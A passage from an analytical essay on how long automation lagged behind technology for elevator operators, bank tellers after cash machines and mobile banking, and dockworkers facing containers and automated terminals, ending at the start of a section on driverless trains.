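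A uniformed attendant could make a building seem more expensive, and department stores used operators to advertise their goods. Not all tenants valued having an attendant, however. A 1926 article in *The American Architect* recommended automatic elevators for apartment houses partly to avoid operators who loafed in the hallway or forgot to stop. Prestige may explain why a few elevators still have attendants today, but it is hard to see why its influence would have weakened so suddenly in the 1950s and 1960s.

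**Old equipment.** Elevators last a long time. The Woolworth Building still had its original 1912 elevators in the era of the World Trade Center, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Elevator*. An owner with working attended cars had to weigh the operators' wages against the cost of new controls and doors and months of disruption, rather than a 2½% surcharge. This fits the long decline after 1950 better than the other explanations do, as owners converted old buildings one at a time.

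### The strike of 1945

On 24 September 1945, during the morning rush, 11,000 elevator operators and other maintenance workers walked out of 975 Manhattan office buildings. The Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945), a cable report in a New Zealand newspaper, put the number of buildings at 1,575 or more. The Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers’ Strike* (1945) reported that both sides had accepted arbitration by the fifth day. According to the union's account, 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*, about 1.5 million people stayed away from work and the strike ended with a ten-year peace agreement.

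Henn says that building owners then demanded a change and that the industry set out to win over the public. Owners plausibly became more interested in automatic elevators after losing a week's business, since an operator who might strike costs an employer more than the wage. But Henn doesn't say when buildings converted, and the other evidence for an effect is weak.

New York's elevator operators had also gone on strike in 1943, two years before the big strike of 1945, and thousands of office workers at Radio City had to climb the stairs, according to the Dominion's *Skyscraper Liftmen on Strike* (1943). In 1947, a strike by 500 operators and other service workers again forced thousands of people in midtown to walk up, according to a report in Pessimists Archive's *Thousands Climb In Elevator Strike*. Nationally, there were more operators in 1950 than in 1940. The system that Otis considered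 good enough for busy offices came about five years after the 1945 strike, and engineers had been working toward it since the 1920s.

Automatic elevators would also have solved only part of the owners' problem. The strikers included other maintenance workers, and by the union's account many office workers stayed home because they would not cross a picket line. According to Parziale's (2021) thesis on the strike, employers saw such solidarity as a threat and responded by securing the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted sympathy strikes. To show that the strike sped up automation, someone would have to compare elevator conversion dates in New York with those in similar cities, much as Feigenbaum and Gross did for telephone exchanges.

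### How much of the half-century was delay

How long automation lagged behind the technology depends on the type of building. A usable automatic elevator was available for private houses from about 1898, but probably few of these houses employed a full-time operator whom it could replace. One suitable for apartment houses with steady traffic was available from about 1926, and their owners may have waited up to 24 years longer than the technology required, though some certainly bought early. Busy office buildings had no suitable automatic elevator until about 1950, so unfinished technology explains nearly all of the well-known half-century delay there.

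The number of operators fell within a decade of 1950. If it declined at a steady rate during the 1960s, it reached half its 1950 level in about 1967. That is seventeen years after push-button elevators became feasible in offices, close to the time AT&T took to convert half its telephones to dial. The census totals don't separate office operators from those in apartment houses, so the lag for offices alone could be somewhat shorter or longer.

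### One occupation out of 271

Elevator operators are unusual because automation eliminated virtually the whole occupation. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census to 2010. Statisticians merge an occupation into another when it becomes too small, so Bessen examined every occupation that had been renamed or absorbed into a broader category. Elevator operator was the only one whose disappearance he attributed largely to automation. According to Fox News' *Machines Have Only Completely Stolen One US Occupation Since 1950*, another 32 vanished because demand for their services fell, and five because technology made them obsolete.

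Automating part of a job affects employment differently from automating all of it. Bessen says machines took over 98% of the work of weaving in the nineteenth century. Each weaver could then produce fifty times as much cloth, so employment would still grow if customers bought more than fifty times as much. Bessen makes a similar argument about bank tellers. But when elevators need no operators, more rides don't create any operating jobs.

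Sorting the causes involves judgment. Bessen attributes the disappearance of telegraph operators to obsolescence, for example, while someone else might call it automation. But counting all five obsolete occupations as automated would raise the total only to six, or about 2% of the list.

A more serious limit is that the count records only whether an occupation disappeared. Telephone operators count as a surviving occupation even though machines took over most of their work, and an occupation that shrank by 90% would count the same as one that doubled. The count is also a poor guide to the number of workers at risk, since even at their peak elevator operators were only about one in 600 American workers. It ends in 2010, and in a column about the research, Bessen cautioned that new AI technologies might have a different effect.

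## Bank tellers, cash machines and mobile banking

Politicians have used the cash machine to argue both sides of the debate about technology and jobs. In 2011 President Obama cited it as an example of businesses managing with fewer workers, according to *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), a post on economist Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist. More recently, Vice President J. D. Vance cited it as evidence that technology usually helps workers, since the number of tellers had risen. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, replies that Vance's account is out of date. Teller employment has fallen by more than 40% since 2007. The usual explanation for the earlier growth is also incomplete.

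### Three decades of cash machines

Before cash machines, bank customers went to a teller to deposit a check, withdraw cash or ask for a balance. Engineers in Sweden and Britain built machines for some of this work in the 1960s, but according to Oks, the early ones tended to swallow cards and pay out the wrong amount. Chemical Bank installed the first American machine on Long Island in 1969. A dependable machine needed a card with a magnetic stripe to identify the customer and an affordable computer to check the account. Banks could buy such machines by the mid-1970s, which is a reasonable date for when it became technically feasible to automate routine cash work.

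Citibank made a large early commitment to cash machines in 1977. At one branch in Queens, most customers preferred to wait in line for a teller, but their reluctance didn't last. Oks puts the cost of a transaction at 27 cents by machine and $1.07 by teller, and the machines also worked at night. They may have attracted customers too. *Moths to the Flame*, a book about computers, reports that Citibank's share of retail deposits was under 5% in 1977 and more than doubled by 1982.

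The saving per customer was probably smaller than the saving per transaction. Someone who used to withdraw a week's cash at the counter might instead make several smaller withdrawals from a machine, and at these prices four machine withdrawals cost as much as one from a teller. Customers also came to expect more from the machines. The Boston Fed's *Banking in the Age of Information Technology* describes how a device meant to automate the teller became an extra service that was expensive to provide.

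Cash machine transactions rose from fewer than 10 million in 1975 to 3.5 billion in 1985 and 10 billion in 1995, according to Craig's Cleveland Fed commentary *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (1997). The number of machines grew from 13,800 in 1979 to about 109,000 in 1994, according to the National Academies. It then more than tripled to 352,000 in 2002, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015). By 2015 it had risen only a little further, to about 400,000.

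Most of the growth in teller numbers came before cash machines were common. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970, and Econlife gives 500,000 for 1985 and 527,000 for 2002. Banks therefore added around 200,000 tellers in fifteen years when they had few machines, and only 27,000 in the next seventeen, when they installed nearly 300,000 machines. The first increase is approximate, because the 1970 figure probably comes from the census and the later ones match surveys of employers.

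Employer-based counts show 497,000 American bank tellers in 1984 and 545,000 in 1995, but some accounts report a decline. *Moths to the Flame* says that banks shed almost 180,000 tellers between 1983 and 1993, more than a third of the total. Both could be right only if banks had hired more than 200,000 tellers between 1993 and 1995, which is hard to believe.

### Fewer tellers per branch, more branches

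Bessen (2015), in the magazine *Finance & Development*, gave the explanation that most later accounts repeat. Between 1988 and 2004, cash machines cut the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The remaining tellers handled less cash and did more *relationship banking* (getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them other services). The economist David Autor, in a passage that Oks quotes, gives nearly the same account but adds that deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches.

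These figures imply that the number of urban tellers went down:

(13 / 20) × 1.43 = 0.93

That is a fall of 7%. The Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* quotes a version in which Bessen starts from 21 tellers per branch. With that figure and a rounder 40% for the growth in branches, the number of tellers falls by 13%. To keep the number of tellers level, the number of branches would have had to grow by 54% to 62%, depending on the starting figure. Rounding doesn't explain the fall, because even 19.5 tellers per branch at the start and 13.5 at the end would give a fall of 1%.

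Meanwhile, the number of tellers nationwide rose slightly, from 545,000 in 1995 to 553,000 in May 2004. Growth outside the cities could account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it. If 80% of tellers worked in urban branches in 1988, and that group then shrank by 7% while the national total rose by 5%, the number of tellers elsewhere would have had to grow by more than half.

The counts may also cover different things. The national figure includes tellers at credit unions, whose offices may be missing from a count of bank branches. It is also a count of people, not hours, so a shift to part-time work would raise it. The figures of 20 and 13 are averages, which could mislead if banks opened most new branches in cities where branches were larger than average. Bessen's article doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures.

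The choice of years probably matters more than any of this. Bessen's well-known graph of tellers and cash machines runs from 1970 to 2010, but his comparison of branches covers only 1988 to 2004. Teller employment was close to flat in those years. Most of its growth came before 1988, and another burst came after 2004.

Bessen's mechanism could still have saved many jobs. If banks had opened no new branches, cutting the number of tellers per urban branch from 20 to 13 would have eliminated 35% of urban teller jobs. New branches made up for between two thirds and four fifths of that loss, depending on which figures are used. Because the offset was only partial, it doesn't support the stronger claim that cash machines increased the number of tellers.

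There is also little evidence that selling made tellers more valuable. Their average pay rose 14%, about as much as consumer prices, from $20,750 a year in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* to $23,620 in the May 2007 edition.

### Deregulation

Changes in the law, as well as cost, led American banks to open branches. In the 1980s and 1990s, just as cash machines were spreading, states relaxed long-standing limits on where a bank could have branches. Those limits had also encouraged banks to buy the machines, because a cash machine did not legally count as a branch and a bank could install one where it could not open an office.

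Bessen accepts that deregulation was part of the reason for the new branches, and in a footnote to his 2016 paper on occupations he also gives it as a partial cause of the surge in bank employment up to the early 1980s. Neither Bessen nor Autor estimates how much of the 43% increase in branches was due to deregulation. If half of it was, cash machines and the branches they made affordable would together have cut the number of urban tellers by 21% (0.65 × 1.215 = 0.79).

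In Britain, by contrast, large banks already had national networks and faced no similar limits. The country had 20,583 bank and building society branches in 1988, 11,026 in 2000 and 8,837 in 2012, according to *Trends in Banking 2017 and onwards* (2017). British banks used cash machines too, yet their branches nearly halved while American banks were opening thousands. Mergers and cost-cutting contributed to the British closures, so the comparison can't measure the effect of American deregulation, but it does suggest that cash machines alone don't lead banks to open more branches.

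A better test would compare towns or banks that got cash machines early with similar ones that got them late, as Feigenbaum and Gross did for dial telephones. Bessen and Oks both rely on national trends, so the number of teller jobs that cash machines eliminated or saved remains uncertain.

### The decline since 2007

The Bureau of Labor Statistics produces two counts of tellers, one from surveying employers and one from surveying households. The household figures below cover only full-time tellers and come from FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series on the St. Louis Fed's website. The employer figures for later years come from the Bureau's May 2011 and May 2020 surveys and from CU Times (2024), a credit union trade publication that reported the May 2023 result.

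| Year | All tellers, employer survey | Full-time tellers, household survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | 279,000 |
| 2004 | 552,860 | 301,000 |
| 2007 | 607,960 | 342,000 |
| 2011 | 544,150 | 283,000 |
| 2020 | 423,570 | 225,000 |
| 2023 | 340,820 | 163,000 |

The number of bank teller jobs fell by 44% between 2007 and 2023, according to the employer survey. Oks uses the full-time series, in which the number of tellers halved between 2010 and 2022. The employer survey is the better guide to the number of jobs because the full-time series leaves out about half of all tellers.

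Oks points out that the story of tellers surviving the cash machine became popular just as it stopped being true. In 2016 Bessen wrote that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers had grown by 2% a year since 2000. In the household series, teller employment grew at nearly the same rate up to 2010, but by 2015 it had fallen below its 2000 level.

Vance may nevertheless be right that the country has more tellers than when the cash machine was created. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 339,200 tellers for 2025, more than the roughly 300,000 in 1970, although the two counts aren't strictly comparable. Oks's reply that there are now far fewer is right if the comparison is with any time from the mid-1980s on, when the machines were in wide use.

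The Bureau projects that the number of tellers will fall by another 13%, to 294,500, by 2035. It expects mobile deposits to keep more customers away from branches, video kiosks to let tellers serve several branches from one place, and newer cash machines to take over tasks such as issuing debit cards. The projected decline of 1.4% a year is much slower than the 3.8% a year between 2011 and 2023. The number of full-time tellers rose from 163,000 in 2023 to 183,000 in 2025, which gives some support to a slowdown.

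Banks can make cuts on this scale without many layoffs. The Bureau expects about 26,800 openings for tellers each year as people retire or change occupations, six times the average yearly loss of jobs. As with telephone operators, high turnover means much of the job loss falls on people who would otherwise have been hired.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has made badly wrong forecasts for tellers before. For 2010 to 2020, it correctly predicted that online and mobile banking would reduce visits to tellers, but it still projected a small increase in the number of tellers, from 560,000 to 567,300. The employer survey of May 2020 found about a quarter fewer than projected.

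### Did the phone remove the need for tellers?

Oks argues that the cash machine and the phone affected tellers differently. The cash machine took over some of their tasks, but customers still came to the branch, so banks had a reason to keep tellers and give them other work. A phone lets customers check a balance, make a payment or deposit a check without visiting a branch. Once customers stop coming, tellers have little left to do, even if they are good at selling.

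Depositing a check by phone required a change in the law as well as phones with cameras. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) traces mobile deposit to the Check 21 Act of 2003, which let banks process an image of a check instead of the paper.

The timing broadly fits Oks's account. The spread of cash machines had slowed years before teller employment fell. The iPhone came out in 2007, and the number of commercial bank branches per person peaked two years later. It has since fallen by nearly 30%, with most of the decline in wealthier areas, where customers tended to take up digital banking first. Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

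Oks draws the general lesson that technology displaces workers when it makes their tasks unnecessary, rather than when it does the tasks for them. Bessen had already distinguished automation from obsolescence, and in the count of occupations that disappeared after 1950, obsolescence was the cause five times as often as automation. By the same reasoning, Oks expects AI to displace few workers while companies fit it into existing jobs, and many more once they organize work around it.

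This is too strong as a general rule, because replacing tasks can displace many workers if few other tasks remain or if demand doesn't grow enough to make up for the labor saved. The automatic elevator ran in the same shaft and carried the same passengers, yet it eliminated the operator's occupation. Automatic switching cut telephone operator employment even though people kept making calls. The cash machine also reduced the number of tellers in a typical urban branch by more than a third.

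Branch closures also explain only part of the recent decline in teller jobs. eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026* cites a Federal Reserve finding that the number of branches fell by 19% between 2014 and 2024. The number of tellers fell by 37% between 2011 and 2023. If we treat the two periods as roughly the same, the average number of tellers per branch fell by about 22% (0.63 / 0.81 is about 0.78), and closures account for a little under half of the total decline.

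The order of events supports the same conclusion. According to Brookings, there were slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, but full-time tellers fell by 39% over those ten years. For most of the 2010s, branches that stayed open were losing tellers. Phones could still be the main cause, because a branch with fewer visitors needs fewer tellers long before the bank closes it.

### Other causes of the decline

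Oks dismisses the financial crisis as a cause of the decline in teller jobs because there were almost as many full-time tellers in 2010 as in 2007. But the employer survey shows a loss of 64,000 by May 2011, nearly a quarter of the decline to 2023. Depositing checks by phone was still new then, so the recession or ordinary online banking probably explains more of this early loss than phone deposits do.

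Teller employment fell by 20% between May 2020 and May 2023, almost as much as it had in the previous nine years. Covid gave customers a strong reason to avoid branches and try banking by phone, so it probably sped up a change that was already happening.

**Mergers.** When two banks merge, they often close overlapping branches. Morisi (1996), in *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, blamed both mergers and technology for the loss of banking jobs in the 1990s. Craig tried to separate the two effects and found that an acquisition reduced employment by only 1 to 2% after controlling for other differences between banks. In the National Academies figures, the number of banking organizations fell by more than a third between 1979 and 1994, while their total employment rose by about 7%. Mergers may have eliminated more jobs since then, because phones make it easier to close a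 branch without losing its customers, but they are unlikely to be the main cause of job losses.

Customers who pay by card or phone have less reason to visit either a teller or a cash machine. The effect of this decline in cash use is hard to separate from the effect of mobile banking, partly because banks' decisions affect both. *Physical Frictions and Digital Banking Adoption* studied cash machine closures in a densely populated city and found that affected customers used the bank's digital services more and cash less. Closures therefore push customers online, but banks also close facilities because customers have already moved online.

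Some customers still need a branch. *Nonparametric Identification of Spatial Treatment Effect Boundaries* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Nguyen, which found that branch closures after mergers reduced local lending in low-income areas by about 10%, with the largest effects on small business loans. This is evidence that branches matter for lending, but little can be inferred from it about whether branches need tellers.

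### Where the jobs went

American commercial banks employed about as many people in 2025 (1.373 million) as in 2010 (1.368 million), according to FRED's *Employment for Finance and Insurance*. Oks's example of Bank of America, where the number of employees fell from 288,000 to 204,000 between 2010 and 2018, is not typical, since employment across the industry rose by 15,000 over that period.

Some of the new jobs went to software developers and customer service staff. Others may be teller jobs under a different name. Kiernan's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* describes banks replacing tellers with hybrid roles that require more digital and problem-solving skills. If people in these roles still cash checks for part of the day, the fall in the number of tellers overstates how much of the work has disappeared. There is no good estimate of how common this is.

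A bank can also choose to keep its staff. *Reorganizing Work Inside the Firm* (Brandimarti, Minni and colleagues, 2026) studies a large Latin American bank that introduced a mobile app in stages. The app automated routine transactions, but the bank did not displace workers. It later redefined their roles to prioritize complex tasks, such as lending to small and medium-sized businesses. One case can't establish what most banks would do, but it shows that automating routine transactions need not lead to immediate job cuts.

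The length of the automation lag for tellers depends on which technology caused the decline. If cash machines caused it, which is doubtful, the lag was more than thirty years, from the mid-1970s, when the machines became technically feasible, to 2007, when teller employment peaked. If phones were the main cause, the lag was only a few years. Teller employment fell by 44% in the sixteen years after the first iPhone, nearly as fast as the number of elevator operators fell after 1950.

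## Dockworkers, containers and automated terminals

The shipping container eliminated most of the work of loading ships by hand within about twenty years of its first voyage. Automated cranes and vehicles have been moving containers in Rotterdam since about 1993, yet fewer than one in ten of the world's main terminals use them. Strong unions bargained over both technologies, so the difference in how fast they spread helps show how long a union can delay automation.

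### The shipping container

Before containers, gangs of dockworkers stowed sacks, barrels and crates piece by piece. On 26 April 1956, the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 truck-sized metal boxes from Newark to Houston on the deck of a converted tanker. According to Marc Levinson's history *The Box* (2006), loading loose cargo cost $5.83 a ton that year, while McLean's staff put the cost for his ship at 15.8 cents a ton.

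That is a 97% saving, but only on loading the ship. Somebody still had to pack each container, and McLean had to buy the containers and the equipment to move them. In Oks's terms, the container worked more like the phone than the cash machine. Packing moved to inland factories and warehouses, and loose sacks stopped coming to the dock.

Before containers could be widely used, shipping lines needed vessels with slots for them, and ports needed much stronger cranes. Manhattan's narrow piers had no room to park containers, so the trade moved to open land in New Jersey. McLean's company used 35-foot boxes and its rival Matson used 24-foot ones, so neither could easily carry the other's. An international committee chose standard lengths in 1964 but took several more years to settle the corner fittings that cranes grip. Regular container service across the Atlantic began in 1966.

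Dockworkers then lost work quickly. By Levinson's count, employers in Manhattan hired 1.4 million days of dock labor in 1963–64 and only 127,000 in 1975–76, a fall of 91%. Some of this work had moved across the harbor to New Jersey, so the loss for the whole port was smaller. The drop came about twenty years after the first container voyage, but only about ten years after standard boxes and suitable ships made the system usable on the main ocean routes.

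### Buying out the work rules

On the Pacific coast, union work rules limited the size of each load and kept gangs large even when some men had nothing to do. In October 1960 the longshoremen's union there, the ILWU, gave up many of these rules in return for money. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers the right to change methods, use labor-saving machines and stop hiring unnecessary men. Longshoremen no longer had to rehandle cargo that arrived at the dock on a pallet. The minimum gang for ordinary cargo was nine men, including a gang boss, plus four more for loading by hand, so an employer who stowed cargo by machine could load with nine men instead of thirteen.

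In exchange, employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. Part of the fund guaranteed longshoremen and clerks a minimum number of hours' pay each week. The rest paid for benefits, including pensions for those who retired early.

The guarantee covered only men who already held full registration, and only if new methods, rather than a decline in trade, reduced their hours. If the fund ran short, the benefits would shrink. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could hold back up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's share of their annual contribution. Employers' payments were therefore capped, while their savings could grow with every new method. The savings began before containers were common, because the new rules applied to pallets and other packaged cargo.

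New York took longer to reach a bargain. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts, defended gangs of 20 until the contract that began in 1964, which let employers cut gangs to 17 in stages. From 1966 employers guaranteed regular longshoremen in the port 1,600 hours' pay a year whether or not there was work, and the next contract raised this to 2,080 hours, a 40-hour week all year round. Unlike the Pacific fund, this guarantee was open-ended, because employers had to pay for more idle hours as containers eliminated more work.

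East Coast employers also agreed in 1960 to pay a royalty of $1 a ton on containers that union members had not packed or unpacked. They still pay it, according to the current contract, published by USMX, the alliance of East and Gulf Coast port employers. Charges added since then bring the total to $5.60 a ton, which goes mainly to wage supplements, health care and other benefits.

These bargains probably delayed the container by a few years at most. New York's dispute over gang sizes ended before the standards were complete and before regular transatlantic service began. An opinion article in Air Freight News argues that West Coast ports prospered because their union accepted machines while dockworkers elsewhere resisted. But it also credits growing trade with Asia, which would have favored the West Coast under any contract.

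### Automated cranes and vehicles

At a modern terminal, a ship-to-shore crane lifts each container off the ship, a vehicle carries it to the storage yard, and a yard crane stacks it until a truck or train collects it. Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis (2022), in *Container Terminal Automation*, call a terminal semi-automated if only the yard cranes work without drivers, and fully automated if the vehicles do too. Most fully automated terminals still have operators in the cabs of the ship-to-shore cranes, though at a few the operators work remotely.

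Knatz and colleagues listed 63 automated terminals in January 2022, including one still under development. Six of them, just under 10%, were American. The three in Los Angeles and Long Beach were fully automated, and the three in Virginia and the Port of New York and New Jersey were semi-automated.

By 2025, 76 container terminals worldwide were at least partly automated, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025*. They made up 9% of the roughly 850 main terminals but nearly 15% of their land area, because automated terminals tend to be large. Fifty of the 76 were only semi-automated.

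Adoption looks like the early part of an S-shaped diffusion curve. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface* reports that there were very few automated terminals until the late 2000s, and that their number then grew faster as manufacturers standardized the equipment and costs fell. It leaves open whether automation will spread to most terminals or remain a niche, and growth at this stage would look the same in either case.

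### Are automated terminals better?

An automated terminal may not do the work as well as a conventional one, so it is uncertain when automation became technically feasible. *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (Hansa, 2021) reports that the International Transport Forum, an OECD body for transport ministers, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than others, and that a port's size, location and organization mattered more. Automation reduced spending on labor but increased spending on equipment, so whether total spending fell depended largely on local wages.

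A survey by the consultancy McKinsey found that operating expenses at automated ports fell by 15 to 35%, while productivity fell by 7 to 15% (King 2019). One executive told McKinsey that ship-to-shore cranes at fully automated terminals made a little over 20 moves an hour, compared with the high 30s at many conventional ones. That gap is much wider than the survey average, so it probably describes some of the worst cases. It would matter a great deal to a shipping line, because a ship that needs 3,000 moves from four cranes spends about 20 hours at the dock at 37 moves an hour per crane and 34 hours at 22.

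Operators of automated terminals are more positive. Knatz and colleagues surveyed operators of 32 terminals, who reported that they got most of the benefits they had expected. The respondents were mostly senior managers judging their own companies' investments, and even they reported that labor savings in the United States and Europe fell slightly short of expectations.

*Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives mixed examples of whether automation improves terminal performance. One American operator spent ten years rebuilding its terminals as a single automated one, doubled its capacity and described it as the most productive in the country. Two other operators, one American and one foreign, said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. GAO did not find enough studies or data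 to settle the question.

A few American ports and terminal operators told GAO that automated cargo equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it would be near or past the end of its working life. At the 8% discount rate used earlier, equipment that lasts 20 years is worth buying only if it recovers its price in less than 9.8 years. If recovery takes 15 years and the equipment then wears out, the savings are worth only 57% of the price. On these estimates, keeping conventional cranes is a sound business decision.

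Other operators could reasonably decide differently. Automated cranes stack containers more densely, which is valuable at a port with no room to expand. Building on empty land is also cheaper than replacing a working terminal, and one operator told GAO that it would not have automated without new land. The amount of cargo matters too, since one of the people GAO interviewed estimated that a terminal needs at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU a year to earn back the investment. (A TEU is the equivalent of one 20-foot container.)

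A further disadvantage is that a terminal still has to pay for its machines when there are no ships, whereas it can call in fewer dockworkers. The International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation* found that automation suits a steady flow of cargo, while larger ships have made the flow more uneven. Its first recommendation is to focus more on flexible labor arrangements, such as a pool of dockworkers whom several terminals can call on at busy times.

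### The strike of 2024 and the new contract

In October 2024, 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) on the East and Gulf Coasts went on strike for three days. According to Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025), they returned to work after employers offered a 62% raise over six years, which would increase top hourly pay from $39 to $63. The two sides postponed the question of automation and settled it in January 2025. Members approved the contract with nearly 99% of the vote, the ILA (2025) announced. It runs until 30 September 2030.

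The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction", and remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. Employers may not use automation or artificial intelligence for clerical work, and clerks must visually check every container that passes through the gate. An employer who breaks the technology rules owes $10,000 a day.

The contract still allows semi-automated yard cranes, but each new one must have its own operator while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. This rule removes much of the reason to buy them. If one person at a desk could supervise five cranes, a yard with 20 new cranes would need only four operators, but the contract requires 20 at those times. The employer still gains from denser stacking but saves little or nothing on operators.

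The union can't block all new technology indefinitely. If an employer proposes equipment that the contract allows, local negotiations can last 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to resolve any remaining disputes, and those it can't resolve must go to arbitration within another 30 days. The arbitrator has 30 days after the hearings to issue a binding decision. Unless both sides agree to extend it, the process takes up to 210 days plus the hearings, a short delay for equipment that may last 20 years.

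### Do unions explain the American delay?

GAO found automated cargo equipment at four of the ten largest American container ports and at nine of ten large foreign ports. Some interviewees said labor agreements made automation harder in the United States, and a few operators had decided against automating partly because they expected union resistance. However, the foreign ports handled more cargo, and more of it went directly from one ship to another, which is easier to automate.

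Counting terminals instead of ports makes the American delay much less obvious. The United States had almost 10% of the world's automated terminals in 2022, and its ports handle roughly 7% of the world's container traffic. More than 90% of terminals worldwide are still conventional, including many in countries where the ILA and ILWU have no members.

Union contracts have had a clearer effect on the kind of automation ports adopt. All three fully automated American terminals are in Los Angeles and Long Beach, where the ILWU represents dockworkers. The three automated terminals on the East Coast are only semi-automated, and the ILA contract now forbids full automation. Los Angeles and Long Beach are the country's two largest container ports, so cargo volume could explain part of this difference.

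Unions can also delay a project through local politics. At Pier 400 in Los Angeles, the port's board narrowly approved a permit for automation, but the city council voted to override it, according to FreightWaves' *Port Report*. Knatz and colleagues nevertheless listed Pier 400 as fully automated by 2022. Since then, automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach has slowed to a "snail's pace" under union pressure, the Journal of Commerce (2026) reported in May. Port sources told the magazine that a terminal now needs the union's support before it asks the port commission for approval.

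West Coast dockworkers have also turned to state legislatures. In 2025 they backed an unsuccessful California bill to keep automated cargo equipment off the state's power grid, and in February 2026 Washington's legislature considered a bill to restrict state funding for port automation (Journal of Commerce, 2026). In April, MGN's *West Coast State Halts Public Funding for Port Automation* (2026) reported that a state had banned public funding for automated cargo equipment at two major ports. Such a ban may have little effect, because most of the American ports and operators GAO interviewed had never applied for or received federal money for automation.

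Unions therefore explain part of the delay at some American terminals, and probably the lack of full automation on the East Coast. But they are a poor explanation for the slow pace of automation worldwide, where high costs and uncertain gains are more likely causes.

Higher union wages also give employers a reason to automate, as they did with elevator operators. Full-time registered workers on the West Coast earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*.

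### Who gains from delay, and who pays

Dockworkers can win such terms because, like train drivers, a few of them can stop a lot of traffic. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen at Los Angeles and Long Beach were negotiating a new contract. The employers said the watchmen make up about 2% of the workforce there, but a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the two ports' cargo (MarineLink, *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations*, 2026).

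The union argues that semi-automated cranes are effectively fully automated. In an essay quoted by Recycling Today, the ILA's executive vice president, Dennis Daggett, wrote that 95% of the work these cranes do is fully automated and that employers' real aim was to eliminate jobs. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* warns that the new contract still leaves members exposed to this kind of automation.

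Employers reply that automation can create work. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that nearly doubled its volume after installing modern yard cranes, with an equal rise in hours worked. If hours rose as fast as volume, the terminal was using about as much labor per container as before, and the cranes had saved land. This supports the employers' claim that the cranes need not eliminate jobs at a growing port, but it doesn't address the union's concern about ports where trade is flat. The Congressional Research Service (2025) adds that changes in trade volume may affect jobs more than automation does.

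Evidence on actual job losses comes mostly from studies funded by either the dockworkers' union or employers. A report commissioned by the union, the ILWU, estimated that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5% of roughly 13,000 jobs, according to SupplyChainBrain. An employer-funded study found that containers moved through automated terminals twice as fast. As APM Research Lab recounts, the union's researchers replied that these terminals had gained cargo by expanding and by diverting it from neighboring terminals.

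If the union's figure of about 600 jobs is right, those workers would earn about $135 million a year at the 2024 West Coast longshore average of $225,000. This helps explain why both sides fight so hard over equipment that may not move containers any faster. Even if an automated terminal is no more efficient overall, its owner may gain by spending less on wages, money the workers would otherwise have earned.

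Terminal operators and shipping lines bear the cost of delay first, though they can pass some of it on to importers, exporters and consumers. There is no good estimate of the total cost, but it is probably small where automation is barely profitable and larger at crowded ports where denser stacking would let more cargo through. Delay mainly benefits workers who already have the jobs. The 1960 agreement protected fully registered men and let their numbers fall as they retired, so it offered nothing to those who would otherwise have replaced them.

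## Train, taxi and truck drivers

Some passenger trains have run with no staff on board since 1981, and people in Phoenix have been able to hail driverless cars since 2020. Neither technology has displaced many drivers yet. At the end of 2023, four decades after unstaffed trains began running, only 11% of the world's metro network ran without staff, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a brief from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). Driverless cars and trucks, by contrast, had only recently become reliable enough for regular service.

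### Trains without drivers

Railway engineers rank automation by *grade of automation*, or GoA:

| Grade | How the train runs |
|---|---|
| GoA1 | A driver controls the train, and equipment stops it if the driver passes a red signal |
| GoA2 | The train drives itself between stations, while a driver in the cab works the doors, starts the train and handles problems |
| GoA3 | The cab is empty, but an attendant on board can work the doors and take over |
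| GoA4 | No staff are on board |

London's Victoria line opened in 1968 at Grade of Automation 2 (GoA2). The driver closed the doors and pressed two buttons, and the train ran to the next platform and stopped. This automated the most visible part of the job, but a person stayed in the cab to watch for passengers caught in a door or lying on the track.

The first lines to run trains without staff on board were the Port Liner in Kobe, Japan, which opened in 1981, and the Lille metro in France, which opened in 1983. Both had doors along the platform edge that opened only when a train was in the station. The doors kept people off the track, so engineers did not have to build a machine that could recognize a person there. Unstaffed operation was therefore technically feasible on new metro lines by the early 1980s.

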